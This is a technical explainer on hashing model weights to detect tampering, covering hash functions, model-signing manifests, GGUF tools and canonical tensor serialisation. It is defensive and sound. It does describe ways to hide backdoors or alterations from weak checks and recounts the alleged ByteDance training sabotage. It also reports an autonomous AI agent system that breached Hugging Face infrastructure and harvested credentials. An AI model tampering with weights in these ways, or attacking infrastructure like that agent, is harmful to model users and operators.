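# Hierarchical hashing of neural network weights: from single tensors to one digest of the whole model

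## What a digest of a model's weights can show

Hierarchical hashing of neural network weights reduces all the numbers in a trained model to one short value, the digest, which changes when any of those numbers changes. The method is called hierarchical because a program hashes the parts of the model first and then hashes their digests together. Someone who recorded a model's digest last month can check whether the model has changed by computing the digest again and comparing two 32-byte strings. Without a digest, they would need to keep a second copy of the whole model, often many gigabytes, and compare the two copies number by number.

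Different digests prove that the hashed bytes differ. Equal digests show that the bytes are the same unless someone has found two different inputs with the same digest, which nobody knows how to do for a sound hash function. Comparing digests does not show whether the model is accurate or safe, and a mismatch alone does not show how large the change is or whether it matters.

### Weights, tensors and the model state

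A neural network turns an input, such as text or an image in numerical form, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. Software stores the weights in tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. A tensor's shape lists the length of each dimension, so a tensor of shape [2, 3] has two rows of three elements. Its dtype is the number format of its elements. The float32 format uses four bytes per number and bfloat16 uses two, so the value 1 is stored as different bytes in each.

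Every tensor also has a name, which the software uses to identify where in the network it belongs. The model state is the full set of named tensors at one moment. In PyTorch, a widely used open-source neural network library, this mapping from names to tensors is called a state dict. Each training step produces a new model state, and so does any later edit.

A toy model with three named tensors will serve as the example throughout:

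| Name | Dtype | Shape | Values | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a.weight | float32 | [2, 3] | 1, 2, 3 in the first row; 4, 5, 6 in the second | 24 bytes |
| a.bias | float32 | [2] | 0, 1 | 8 bytes |
| b.weight | float32 | [3, 4] | zero except 5 at [0, 1] and 7 at [2, 3] | 48 bytes |

Positions count from zero, so [0, 1] means the first row and second column. The layers can be read as a small network in which layer b turns four input numbers into three, and layer a turns those three into two. Layer b turns the input (1, 1, 1, 1) into (5, 0, 7). Layer a then multiplies this result by its weights and adds its bias, which gives (26, 63).

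Now suppose someone changes the zero at position [0, 2] of b.weight to 9. The output for (1, 1, 1, 1) changes, but the output for any input whose third number is zero stays the same, so a tester who tried only such inputs would miss the change. The digest of b.weight would change regardless of which inputs the tester tried. Real backdoors work on the same principle at a larger scale, with a model that behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input.

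### Cryptographic hash functions

A cryptographic hash function maps data of any length to a short digest of fixed length and satisfies certain security properties (Gan and Ghodsi, *Sentry*, 2025). SHA-256, a US government standard, produces a 256-bit digest whether the input is one small tensor or a whole model. Because there are more possible inputs than digests, some different inputs must share a digest, and the function's security depends on how hard such inputs are to find.

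Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs x and y with H(x) = H(y), where H is the hash function. Second-preimage resistance concerns an input that is already fixed: given x, nobody can feasibly find a different y with H(y) = H(x). (Gan and Ghodsi also list preimage resistance, the difficulty of finding an input for a given digest, which matters less when the weights are no secret.)

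Finding any two inputs with the same digest takes far less computation than finding a second input that matches the digest of a fixed one. An attacker who can choose both inputs can compute digests until two match, which takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit digest, or 2^128 for SHA-256. At 10^21 digests a second, that would take about ten billion years. If one input is fixed, plain trial takes about 2^256 attempts. A known shortcut for very long inputs reduces this number, but it remains far above 2^128.

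The property a check relies on depends on who might cheat. An outsider who replaces the weights of a published model must match an existing digest, which requires a second preimage. A dishonest publisher needs only a collision, which is easier to find. The publisher can prepare a clean model for auditors and a backdoored one for users, vary both until their digests match, and only then announce the digest. The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 don't protect against such a publisher, because researchers have produced collisions for both, although nobody has published a practical second-preimage attack on either.

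Checksums and fast hashes do not resist deliberate tampering. The checksum CRC-32 was designed to catch transmission and disk errors, and with 32 bits it misses random corruption only about once in four billion cases. But CRC-32 is linear, meaning that flipping a given set of bits always has the same effect on the checksum, whatever the rest of the data. An attacker can therefore alter any weights and then solve for four bytes elsewhere, the size of one float32 weight, that restore the original checksum.

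The popular fast hash xxHash has a similar weakness. Its 64-bit version, XXH64, reads long inputs as 8-byte words in four parallel lanes and updates a running value for each lane by multiplying with odd constants, adding and rotating bits. These steps are all reversible, so an attacker who alters one word can compute a replacement for a later word in the same lane that restores the running value to what it would have been, leaving the final hash unchanged. In a float32 tensor, the replacement word overwrites two weights, perhaps among millions. xxHash remains a reasonable tool for detecting a truncated download or a failing disk, because those errors are accidental.

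### Who might alter the weights, and when

A trusted party computes the reference digest, and a user computes the digest again before using the model. The check is meant to detect changes someone makes to the weights in between. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the people who sign and verify are secure, but that an attacker can tamper with the model at any point before it reaches the graphics processor's memory. The attacker may intercept the model in transit, edit it on the user's storage, or take over a model hub, a site that stores and distributes models. The reference digest also needs protection, usually a digital signature, because an attacker who can replace both the weights and the reference can make them match.

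This is a practical concern because models often change hands. When Google announced a software library for signing models in April 2025, it described a typical path in which one team trains a large general model, another fine-tunes it (trains it further for a narrower task), and the result goes into an application. Between stages, the model passes through a hub. Google called the weights "uninspectable", and reading through billions of numbers will not reveal that a few thousand are wrong. Google recommended verifying a model when it arrives at a hub, when someone selects it for deployment, and when someone uses it as the starting point for further training.

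Google made this conditional on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. If an attacker corrupts the model before anyone computes the reference digest, that digest identifies the corrupted model, and later checks will pass as long as the corrupted weights haven't changed.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent system attacked the model hub's production infrastructure. The system used a malicious dataset to run code on a processing machine, collected credentials and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. A user who had kept reference digests of some models from before the intrusion could check those models for tampering without relying on the company's investigation.

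### The ByteDance case

In the best-known case of sabotage, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, dismissed an intern in 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*, though the company rejected some claims about the damage as exaggerated. A court later ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), which cited a ruling that Bloomberg had reviewed. As of October 2026, there was no published appeal judgment.

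The evidence that stored data was altered, as distinct from interference with training, comes from only one side, former colleagues whose account Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) relays. They allege that a small text-to-image project began to fail in March 2024. The project used a text encoder, a separate pre-trained model that turns captions into tensors, and kept the encoder's outputs on a shared disk. By their account, a hidden function added random noise to those tensors and then rescaled them to their original L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared elements. The usual statistics looked normal, but the generated images degraded into patches of colour. The lead researcher spent weeks adjusting training settings and examining the storage. Training recovered after he cleared the cache, downloaded the original encoder weights again and locked the permissions.

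Accounts differ on what changed. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) relays a version in which the noise went into the encoder's weights, and a public complaint, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, alleges that the intern modified checkpoints, which are saved model states. The former intern denies "poisoning" anything and says he stopped another intern's jobs about five times over about ten days. ByteDance's internal notice dates the interference to June and July 2024, so it does not support the allegation about March.

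Whether or not the allegation is proven, the technique would defeat any check based on summary statistics. In the toy model, reversing the six elements of a.weight so that they run from 6 down to 1 leaves the mean at 3.5, the variance unchanged and the L2 norm at √91, but it changes the bytes and therefore the digest. File dates are not reliable evidence either, because the colleagues also describe scripts that restored the modification times of altered system files.

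Comparing the encoder's weights with a reference digest would have exposed the noise within minutes if it had been added to the weights. The comparison would not have detected noise added only to the cached outputs, which need their own reference digest.

### Exact and perceptual hashing

With an exact hash such as SHA-256, changing one bit of one weight gives an unrelated digest, so the distance between two digests does not show how similar the models are. Some research on "model hashing" instead develops perceptual hashes, which should stay nearly the same when a model changes a little, so that its owner can recognise a disguised copy.

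Yang and Chen (2025), in *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, build such a hash for convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. They discard weights of small magnitude, split the rest into segments and compute two statistics for each segment: skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution of values is, and kurtosis, which measures how peaked it is. They add features of the network's structure and convert everything into a string of bits. If the distance between two models' hashes falls below a threshold, the method treats one model as a copy of the other. The hash is meant to change little when a model is fine-tuned or pruned (stripped of its less important weights), while either change would produce a completely different SHA-256 digest.

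Using a threshold leads to errors. Yang and Chen cite an earlier method, based on graph neural networks, that detected over 98% of pirated models and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. That may be accurate enough to search a large collection for suspected copies that a person will then examine, but it is not nearly accurate enough to verify that a file is the one its publisher released.

Yang and Chen also propose a second hash for finding tampered regions, and report an average localisation accuracy of up to 99.9%. It divides the weights into blocks and feeds the mean of each block into a chaotic function, which magnifies tiny differences between means. A change that leaves the mean the same therefore leaves the hash the same. If a.weight were one block, an attacker could swap its 1 and its 6 without changing the mean of 3.5 or the hash. The method may well catch the kinds of tampering in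 its experiments, but it lacks the second-preimage resistance needed to detect deliberate tampering reliably. From here on, "digest" means the output of an exact, cryptographic hash.

### Hashing the parts, then their digests

The simplest exact digest of the toy model would come from joining all 80 bytes and hashing them in one go. The hierarchical version hashes each tensor separately. Let ⟨a.weight⟩ stand for the bytes that represent a.weight, and let ‖ mean joining byte strings end to end. Then:

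d₁ = H(⟨a.weight⟩)

d₂ = H(⟨a.bias⟩)

d₃ = H(⟨b.weight⟩)

D = H(d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ d₃)

D is the digest of the model. If someone changes the 5 in b.weight to 6, d₃ and therefore D change, while d₁ and d₂ stay the same. Anyone who kept all four values can see that the change is in b.weight. After a legitimate edit to that tensor, they need to rehash only b.weight and the short string of digests. In Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi offer the option of a single digest for the model or additional digests for each layer. They recommend the per-layer option when an auditor wants to verify that fine-tuning changed only certain layers. Splitting a large tensor into chunks or combining the digests pairwise in a Merkle tree adds more levels to the hierarchy.

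The extra level of hashing does not weaken the check. Suppose two versions of the toy model differ in the bytes of at least one tensor but have the same D. If their joined strings d₁ ‖ d₂ ‖ d₃ differ, the last hash has given the same output for two different inputs. If the strings are identical, the altered tensor has the same digest as the original. Both cases are collisions in H, so anyone who can find two such versions can also find a collision in H.

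The formula still does not include the tensor names, so renaming a.bias would not change D. It also does not specify how to turn each tensor into bytes.

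## Deciding what the digest covers

The digest D of the toy model covers only the values of three tensors. A program could instead hash the file that contains those tensors, or every file the publisher distributes with them. This choice determines which changes a later check will detect, and how often the check will fail when nobody has altered a weight.

### Files, shards, tensors and memory

Hashing whole files is the easiest option, because the program doesn't need to understand the file format. People who download models from Hugging Face often have a reference digest to start from, since Hugging Face's *MDB Shard File Format Specification* requires a SHA-256 digest of each file's contents for uploads to the hub's model repositories. A program can also divide a large file into fixed-size chunks, sometimes called file shards, and hash each one separately so that several processor cores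 share the work. (People also use "shard" for one of the several files that together hold a large model's weights. Re-sharding means dividing the weights among files differently.)

A program that understands the format can hash the tensors themselves, meaning their names, dtypes, shapes and values, and leave out everything else in the file. It can do this with the tensors on disk or, after loading the model, with the tensors in memory. Common changes affect these digests differently:

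| Change | Files or file shards | Tensors on disk | Tensors in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the same tensors again with other software | Usually changes | Same | Same |
| Dividing the weights among more or fewer files | Changes | Same | Same |
| Editing the description inside a weight file | Changes | Same | Same |
| Converting from safetensors to GGUF | Changes | Usually changes | Usually changes |
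| Quantising the weights | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Loading the weights in a different dtype | Same | Same | Changes |
| Altering a weight after loading | Same | Same | Changes |

Suppose the toy model is stored in one safetensors file. Safetensors is a common format in which each file starts with a header listing every tensor's name, dtype, shape and position. If the publisher moves b.weight to a second file, neither file matches the old file digest, but all three tensor digests stay the same. A user who kept only the file digest could not tell this harmless change from an attack.

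GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. Converting a model to GGUF renames its tensors, so that model.layers.0.self_attn.k_proj.weight becomes blk.0.attn_k.weight, and may change their dtypes. For Llama models, the converter also reorders the rows of some matrices. Digests of the original tensors are therefore little use for checking the converted model. A user can instead verify the original safetensors files, repeat the conversion with the same version of the converter and compare the result with the published GGUF file. This works only if the converter always produces the same output from the same input.

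Quantising a model means storing its weights in fewer bits, usually by rounding them. This changes the digest at every level, even when the weights keep their values. For example, converting the toy model from float32 to bfloat16 reduces its 80 bytes to 40 and changes all three tensor digests, although bfloat16 can represent the whole numbers from 0 to 7 exactly.

Only a digest of the tensors in memory can detect a change that happens after the program has read the file, such as one caused by a faulty memory chip or malicious code in the loader. But ordinary loaders may also change the tensors by converting the dtype, merging several matrices into one or dividing a tensor among GPUs. The reference digest therefore has to come from a trusted run with the same software and settings.

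### The OpenSSF Model Signing manifest

The model-signing library that Google announced in April 2025 hashes files. It belongs to Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, and uses a format called Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Model Signing, or OMS. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists every file in the model with its digest, and one signature that covers the whole list. The files can include weights, configuration, tokenisers and datasets.

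If a publisher signs each file separately, users can mix signed files that were never meant to work together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. An attacker could do the same on purpose, for example by pairing the current weights with an old configuration file that has a known flaw. Signing one list of all the files prevents this. In Red Hat's demonstration, a small language model, Granite 3.2 2B, passed verification but failed after its config.json file was deleted, even though the weights had not changed.

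The library also computes a root digest for the model. It joins the file digests in manifest order and hashes the result with SHA-256, much like the formula for D. The calculation leaves out file names, so renaming a file without changing its place in the list doesn't change the root digest. Full verification still fails, because the signed manifest contains the old name, but the omission matters when people use the root digest alone. securesign's *Model Transparency*, a modified version of the library, includes a command that prints only the model's digest, and signed statements about a model, such as test results, can use the root digest to identify it.

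By default, the library hashes each file with SHA-256 and skips files that belong to Git. The signer can exclude other paths, such as a README. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 began recording the excluded files in the signature so that the verifier can skip them automatically. It also added an option to ignore files that are not in the manifest. This option is convenient when a user keeps notes beside the model, but it also lets an attacker add a file without causing a mismatch. Some loaders look for optional files by name and could load the attacker's file.

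Covering too many files also causes problems. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, project contributor ralphbean considers a model that collects signed statements as it moves from its producer to a hub and then to a company. If a signature covers the model and some of those statements, the company can't delete any of the covered statements without invalidating the signature.

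For large files, the signer can list file shards instead of whole files. *Change default shard size to 1GB* (spencerschrock, February 2025) raised the default shard size from about 1 MB to 1 GB, which made manifests 99.9% smaller. A 500 GB model now needs about 500 entries instead of about 500,000. The verifier has to divide files the same way as the signer, because a file's SHA-256 digest cannot be calculated from the digests of its shards. The library can read the right settings from the signature.

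Hashing by file should make small updates fast, since most files stay the same, but the library does not yet reuse the digests of unchanged files. Correcting the README of a 500 GB model means hashing all 500 GB again before signing, which can take hours. *feat* (edonadei, 2025), a contributor's proposal, would add a function that verifies the old signature, takes the digests of unchanged files from it and hashes only new files and those the user lists as changed. If the user forgets to list a changed file, the new manifest will contain that file's old digest, and the next full verification will fail rather than accept the altered file.

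None of this provides tensor digests. The documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing* names tensors as a possible component of a manifest, but the library supports only files and file shards. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* mentions individual tensors and slices of tensors as possible additions in future releases. Version 1.1.1, released in October 2025 and listed as the latest in the package index (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025), has the same limit, as does the Go version, sampras343's *Model Transparency Go*. Anyone who needs to recognise the same weights after re-saving or re-sharding has to compute tensor digests with other software.

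### gguf-hash: tensor bytes without their labels

A GGUF file contains metadata as well as tensors, and people often edit the metadata after publishing a model. llama.cpp's command-line program *llama-gguf-hash* leaves the metadata out, so users can still check the tensors after such an edit. It prints a digest for the whole model and one for each tensor, so users can trace a mismatch to a particular tensor. The default hash, XXH64, suits the developers' automated tests, but users concerned about tampering need to select SHA-256.

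In llama.cpp's source file *gguf-hash.cpp*, the model-wide digest covers only the tensors' raw bytes. The program feeds these bytes into one running hash in file order, without adding names, shapes, dtypes or lengths. For the toy model, the result would be the hash of the 80 joined bytes. The program computes the tensor digests separately and does not combine them into the model-wide one.

Names appear only as labels beside the tensor digests, and the program uses them to look up the expected values in a saved manifest. If someone swaps the names of two different tensors, the model-wide digest stays the same but both tensor digests fail to match. If someone gives a tensor an entirely new name, the program finds no entry for it, prints "Not Found" beside the name and still reports success if everything else matches. A renamed tensor would probably stop the model from loading, so this gap is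 unlikely to hide an attack, but the success message is misleading.

Leaving out dtypes is more serious. Both float16 and bfloat16 use two bytes per number, but they divide the bits differently. The two bytes that represent 1 in float16 represent 1/128 in bfloat16. Changing a tensor's label from one format to the other therefore changes almost every number in it without changing its bytes, so the tensor's digest and the model-wide digest will still match.

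The metadata that gguf-hash ignores can also affect the model's behaviour. It usually includes the tokeniser and the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. An attacker could add a hidden instruction to the template without changing any tensor.

Another set of scripts, *GGUF Tools*, prints separate SHA-256 digests for the general metadata, the tensors' metadata and the tensor data, as well as one for everything together. Users therefore don't have to choose between ignoring all the metadata and using a check that fails after every edit. Someone who expects a corrected description can check that only the general metadata has changed, then read it to see whether the edit was harmless. The scripts sort the fields before hashing them, so their order in the file doesn't affect the digests.

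### Two hashes for image-model add-ons

Add-ons for image generators are small files of extra tensors that teach a model a new style or subject. The extension sd-webui-additional-networks, made for a popular image-generation interface, has used two hashes to index these files, both based on SHA-256. Code hosted on Hugging Face shows how each one works. Neither is reliable for detecting tampering, because of which data the code hashes and how much of the output it keeps.

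The older hash skips the first 1 MiB of the file, reads the next 64 KiB and keeps only the first 8 hexadecimal digits of the digest. In a 100 MiB add-on, it reads 1/1,600 of the file, and an attacker can alter weights anywhere else without changing the hash. If the file is no longer than 1 MiB, the code reads nothing and returns e3b0c442, the start of the SHA-256 digest of an empty input. All files that small therefore have the same hash, as would the toy model.

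Eight hexadecimal digits, or 32 bits, are also too few. An attacker who changed the bytes that the code reads could match a given hash after about 4.3 billion attempts, which is feasible on a home computer. The fixed starting point also causes false alarms. The safetensors header comes before the tensor data, so a longer description in the header pushes the data further into the file and changes which bytes fall within the 64 KiB that the code reads. The hash then changes even though every weight is the same.

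The newer hash fixes these problems. The code reads the header's length from the first 8 bytes of the file, skips the header, hashes everything after it and keeps all 64 digits of the result. The hash changes if any stored weight changes, but not if someone edits the description. However, skipping the header also leaves out the tensors' names, dtypes and shapes, which are stored there.

A network of two small layers shows the consequence. Layer p runs first and layer q second, and each has a 2 × 2 matrix of weights:

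| Name | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| p.weight | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| q.weight | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

For the input (1, 0), layer p gives (1, 0) and layer q turns this into (1, 1). Suppose an attacker opens the header and swaps the two names, leaving the data where it is. Layer p now uses q's old matrix and gives (1, 1), which layer q, using p's old matrix, turns into (2, 1). The model's output is different, but the newer hash is the same because every byte after the header is the same. The file loads without an error, since both tensors have the required shape. Image generators repeat similar layers many times, so a real add-on contains many pairs of tensors that an attacker could swap.

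A better digest would include each tensor's name, dtype and shape along with its values, and leave out only the free-text description.

### What else to include

A PyTorch state dict contains most of what a model learned in training, but other data can also change how the model behaves. Before computing a reference digest, the publisher should decide whether to cover each of the following items, and record those decisions beside the digest so that later users know what a match means.

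- Buffers are tensors that the model uses but the optimiser does not adjust, such as the running averages in batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values passing between layers. Changing them changes the output. A program that hashes only the tensors PyTorch classes as parameters will miss them, so it should go through the state dict instead. Even the state dict leaves out buffers that the developer marked as non-persistent, which the software normally recomputes from the code and configuration.

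- Tied weights are one tensor that the model uses under two names, often for both the first and last layers of a language model. Some software saves the tensor once and some saves it twice. The digest needs a rule that gives the same result in both cases.

- Adapters are small sets of tensors that modify a larger model without changing its own weights. Debian's *gguf.md* lists LoRA adapters, the most common type, as a separate kind of GGUF file. The digest of the base model stays the same whichever adapter someone adds, so a deployed model needs a digest for each. The adapter's configuration matters too, because it sets how strongly the adapter acts. Merging the adapter into the base model produces new weights, which need a new reference digest.

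- Optimiser state is what the training software needs in order to continue training. The common optimiser Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, so its state holds about twice as many numbers as the model. A publisher can leave this out of the digest of a finished model. For a checkpoint from which someone will resume training, the digest should include it, together with the step count, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data. An attacker who alters any of these can change the next weights without touching the current ones.

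- The configuration tells the software how to use the tensors. In many language models, for example, the same attention matrices can serve 16 heads or 32, where a head is a part of the layer that processes its share of the numbers separately. Changing that setting gives different outputs from identical weights, and the model may still load normally.

- The tokeniser converts text into the numbers that a language model reads, and converts the model's output back into text. If someone exchanges the entries for "yes" and "no", the model will treat each word as the other. The chat template belongs with the tokeniser.

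- Code beside the weights can do anything the user's account permits, and some models need custom Python files to load. Older PyTorch weight files can also contain instructions that run during loading. For those files, the user should check a file digest before opening them, since by the time a program can hash the loaded tensors, a malicious instruction may already have run.

An OMS manifest of the whole folder covers any of these items that are in the folder's files, unless the signer excludes them. It does not cover an adapter downloaded separately or the installed version of PyTorch. A digest of the tensors covers fewer items but still matches after the publisher re-saves or re-shards the model. A publisher can provide both, so that users can check the files they download and later recognise the same weights in different files.

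## Writing a tensor as unambiguous bytes

SHA-256 takes a string of bytes as its input, and programs can turn a tensor into bytes in many ways. A canonical serialisation is a rule that fixes one of them, so that the person who computes the reference digest and the person who checks it hash the same bytes. The rule has to meet two requirements:

- Equal tensors must give equal bytes. If they don't, the check can fail when nobody has changed anything.
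- Different tensors must give different bytes. If they don't, an attacker can exchange one for the other without changing the digest, however strong the hash function is.

### How a rule can fail

A program that hashes a tensor's bytes in the order they are stored in memory breaks the first requirement. Some software stores a.weight row by row, as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and some stores it column by column, as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. Each element has the same row and column either way, but the bytes are in a different order, so the digests differ.

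Leaving out the shape breaks the second requirement. The 24 bytes of a.weight also describe a tensor of shape [3, 2], with the rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). In the toy model, this version of layer a could not take the three numbers that layer b produces as input, so the software would stop with an error. A program that takes the shape from the file and has nothing to compare it with would use the wrong matrix.

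Two different tensors can have the same digest if the program joins the fields without marking where each one ends, even if it includes every field. Suppose it writes the name, then a dtype label (BF16 for bfloat16, F16 for float16), then the values. The output for a bfloat16 copy of a.weight then starts with a.weightBF16, and so does the output for a float16 tensor named a.weightB. If the same 12 bytes of values follow, the digests are the same, although the first element is 1 in the bfloat16 tensor and 1.875 in the float16 tensor.

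### PyTorch's built-in tensor hash

PyTorch's *torch.hash_tensor* hashes a tensor but does not meet the second requirement. It converts each element to a 64-bit float or integer and combines the resulting bit patterns with XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they agree.

XOR doesn't depend on the order of the elements, so reversing a.weight to run from 6 down to 1 leaves the hash unchanged. Equal elements also cancel in pairs, so any tensor whose elements are all equal hashes to 0 if it has an even number of them.

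The ten zeros in b.weight contribute nothing, so the hash depends only on the 5 and the 7. Their 64-bit patterns are 4014000000000000 and 401C000000000000 in hexadecimal, and their XOR is 0008000000000000. Moving the 5 and the 7 to other positions doesn't change this result. The attacker who changed the zero at [0, 2] to 9 could hide the change by also setting the zero at [1, 2] to 9. Both elements multiply the third input number, so the altered model would still behave normally whenever that number is zero.

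The conversion to 64 bits also removes the dtype, so float32 and bfloat16 copies of a.weight have the same hash. The function will detect an accidental change to a single number, but it does not protect against tampering.

### Equal bits or equal numbers

Both requirements depend on what "equal" means. For a digest that should detect tampering, the best definition is that two tensors are equal if they have the same dtype, the same shape and the same bits at every position. A looser definition would compare the numbers that the bits represent, which gives different results for zeros and NaN.

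Floating-point formats have a positive and a negative zero. In float32, they differ only in the sign bit, and a comparison treats them as equal. Negative zeros are common in pruned models. Pruning a weight of −3 by multiplying it by 0 gives −0, whereas setting it to 0 gives +0. The two pruned tensors contain the same numbers but have different digests.

NaN, short for "not a number", is the result of an invalid operation such as 0/0. Float32 has 16,777,214 bit patterns that mean NaN. In a numerical comparison, NaN is unequal to everything, including itself, so a tensor that contains one does not equal its own exact copy. Comparing bits avoids this problem.

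Some programmers go further and try to ignore small rounding differences. Interpause (2023), in *PyTorch Tensor and Model Weights Deterministic Hexdigest*, published a short script that does this by rescaling each floating-point tensor so that its smallest element becomes 0 and its largest becomes 255, then keeping only whole numbers. The elements of a.weight become 0, 51, 102, 153, 204 and 255. They would become the same six numbers if someone doubled every weight or added 10 to each, so the script gives all three tensors the same hash. (It also leaves out the dtype and shape, and uses xxHash.)

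No canonical serialisation can treat all nearly equal numbers as equal. If any two numbers less than 0.1 apart had to give the same bytes, then 1 and 1.05 would match, 1.05 and 1.1 would match, and so on until every number gave the same bytes. Rounding avoids this, but two numbers on opposite sides of a rounding boundary get different bytes however close they are.

Comparing numbers instead of bits can still be useful when nobody suspects tampering. A developer checking whether two pruning programs gave the same result can replace every −0 with +0, and every NaN with one chosen pattern, before hashing. For tamper detection, this would discard information that an attacker could use. The signs of the ten zeros in b.weight can hold ten bits of hidden data, which malicious code shipped with the model could read. The sign can also affect ordinary arithmetic, because dividing 1 by +0 gives infinity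 and dividing it by −0 gives minus infinity. Hashing the bits does cause a mismatch when a harmless program rewrites the zeros, but a user who expected an untouched model would probably want to know about that.

### Row-major order and strides

The strict definition compares elements by their position in the grid, so the bytes must not depend on where the elements are stored in memory. They are usually written in row-major order, with the last index changing fastest. For a.weight, this gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.

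PyTorch records a tensor's memory layout using strides. The stride of a dimension is the number of elements to move in memory when that dimension's index increases by one. If a.weight is stored row by row, its strides are 3 and 1, and element [i, j] is at position 3i + j. If it is stored column by column, its strides are 1 and 2, and the element is at position i + 2j.

Transposing a matrix in PyTorch swaps its sizes and strides but leaves the data in place. The matrix p.weight from the add-on example has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its transpose has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which makes it equal to q.weight. Since p.weight and its transpose have the same shape, [2, 2], and use the same memory, a program that hashes only the memory and the shape would give these two different matrices the same digest.

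Slices cause another problem. The first two columns of b.weight form a [3, 2] tensor, but in memory two elements from outside the slice follow each pair. A program that reads 24 bytes from the start of the slice would hash some elements outside it and miss some inside it. Calling PyTorch's contiguous() before hashing solves both problems, because it copies the elements into row-major order if they aren't already.

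*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for checking neural network computations that someone else has run, instead serialises each weight tensor as its raw bytes, dtype, shape and stride, and hashes the result with SHA-256. If the raw bytes come straight from memory, including the stride meets the second requirement, because it distinguishes p.weight from its transpose. But the rule does not meet the first requirement, because the row-by-row and column-by-column versions of a.weight have equal elements but different strides, and so different digests.

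PyTorch users often switch image models to a layout called channels-last, which can run faster on GPUs. The switch changes the strides but not the weights or shapes. Saving a model can also change the strides. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* explains that safetensors files don't store strides. A tensor laid out column by column therefore comes back row by row after being saved and reloaded.

If the hashing rule includes strides, calling contiguous() first doesn't fully solve the problem. The stride of a dimension of size 1 has no effect, so PyTorch treats the tensor as contiguous whatever that stride is. Two contiguous tensors of shape [1, 3] can therefore have identical bytes but different strides. The parties to a TAO check can avoid false mismatches by loading the same file with the same software. Otherwise, it is safer to write the elements in row-major order and leave out the strides.

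### Dtypes and byte order

The dtype label has to identify the exact number format, not just a size and type such as "float8", because the same bytes can represent different numbers in formats of the same size. The safetensors labels in onnx-safetensors' *Source code for onnx_safetensors._safetensors_io* include two 8-bit floats, F8_E4M3, with four exponent bits and three fraction bits, and F8_E5M2, with five and two. The byte 38 (in hexadecimal) means 1 in F8_E4M3 and 0.5 in F8_E5M2. PyTorch also supports a variant of E4M3 for some AMD processors, in which 38 means 0.5 and the byte that means −0 in the other two formats means NaN.

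NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, has no bfloat16 type of its own, so programs often convert bfloat16 tensors to float32 before passing them to it. The conversion is exact, but it makes a bfloat16 tensor indistinguishable from a float32 tensor with the same values. A hashing program should instead reinterpret the tensor as plain bytes, which leaves the data unchanged, and record the original dtype.

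Numbers longer than one byte also need a byte order. The float32 value 1 is 00 00 80 3F in little-endian order, which puts the least significant byte first, and 3F 80 00 00 in big-endian order. Software that reads the little-endian bytes as big-endian gets about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴¹ instead of 1. Nearly all current computers are little-endian, so if the rule is to always use little-endian order, only big-endian machines have to reverse the bytes before hashing.

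### Packed 4-bit weights

Programs usually store four-bit numbers two to a byte. The rule has to specify which of the two goes in the lower half, and it should require zeros in the unused half of the last byte when the tensor has an odd number of elements. Otherwise two programs could fill that half differently and get different digests for the same tensor.

Many quantised formats also group weights into blocks that share a scale. In GGUF's Q4_0 format, a block of 32 weights takes 18 bytes: a 2-byte float16 scale and 16 bytes of packed 4-bit numbers. To recover a weight, the software subtracts 8 from its 4-bit number and multiplies the result by the scale. GGUF's type list also includes the newer MXFP4 format, which uses a 1-byte scale and takes 17 bytes per block.

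Different blocks can represent the same weights. For example, the numbers 2, 4 and −6 (after subtracting 8) with a scale of 1 give the same weights as 1, 2 and −3 with a scale of 2. It's simpler to hash the blocks exactly as they are stored, with a label that names the packing format. Converting everything to float32 first would remove the ambiguity, but the digest would then miss changes to the stored data that leave the weights the same.

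Other quantisation tools keep the scales in a separate tensor. Doubling a scale doubles every weight that depends on it but leaves the packed numbers unchanged, so the model's digest has to include both tensors.

### Length prefixes and names

The a.weightBF16 example failed because nothing marked the end of the name. A separator character would help only if it could never appear inside a field, and tensor values can contain any byte. A length prefix works for every field. The program writes the field's length, in a format that always shows where the length ends, and then the field.

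The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a hash function with this rule built in. Kelsey, Chang and Perlner (2016), in *SHA-3 Derived Functions*, define TupleHash, which takes a list of strings and gives ("abc", "d") and ("ab", "cd") different digests. Before each string, it writes the string's length in bits, and before that length, it writes the number of bytes the length occupies. The name a.weight is 64 bits long, so its prefix is 01 40, where 40 is hexadecimal for 64. The two colliding headers now differ from the second byte:

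- 01 40 a.weight 01 20 BF16
- 01 48 a.weightB 01 18 F16

TupleHash appends the requested digest length and hashes everything with a function from the SHA-3 family, so it can't produce a SHA-256 digest. However, a program can apply the same prefixes and pass the result to SHA-256. NIST decided in March 2025 to revise the document by Kelsey and colleagues, so anyone adopting TupleHash should record which edition they used.

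In PyCryptodome, a Python cryptography library, TupleHash's update function treats each byte string it receives as a separate field. This is convenient for names and shapes, but a program that passes a large tensor in several pieces will get a different digest from one that passes it whole.

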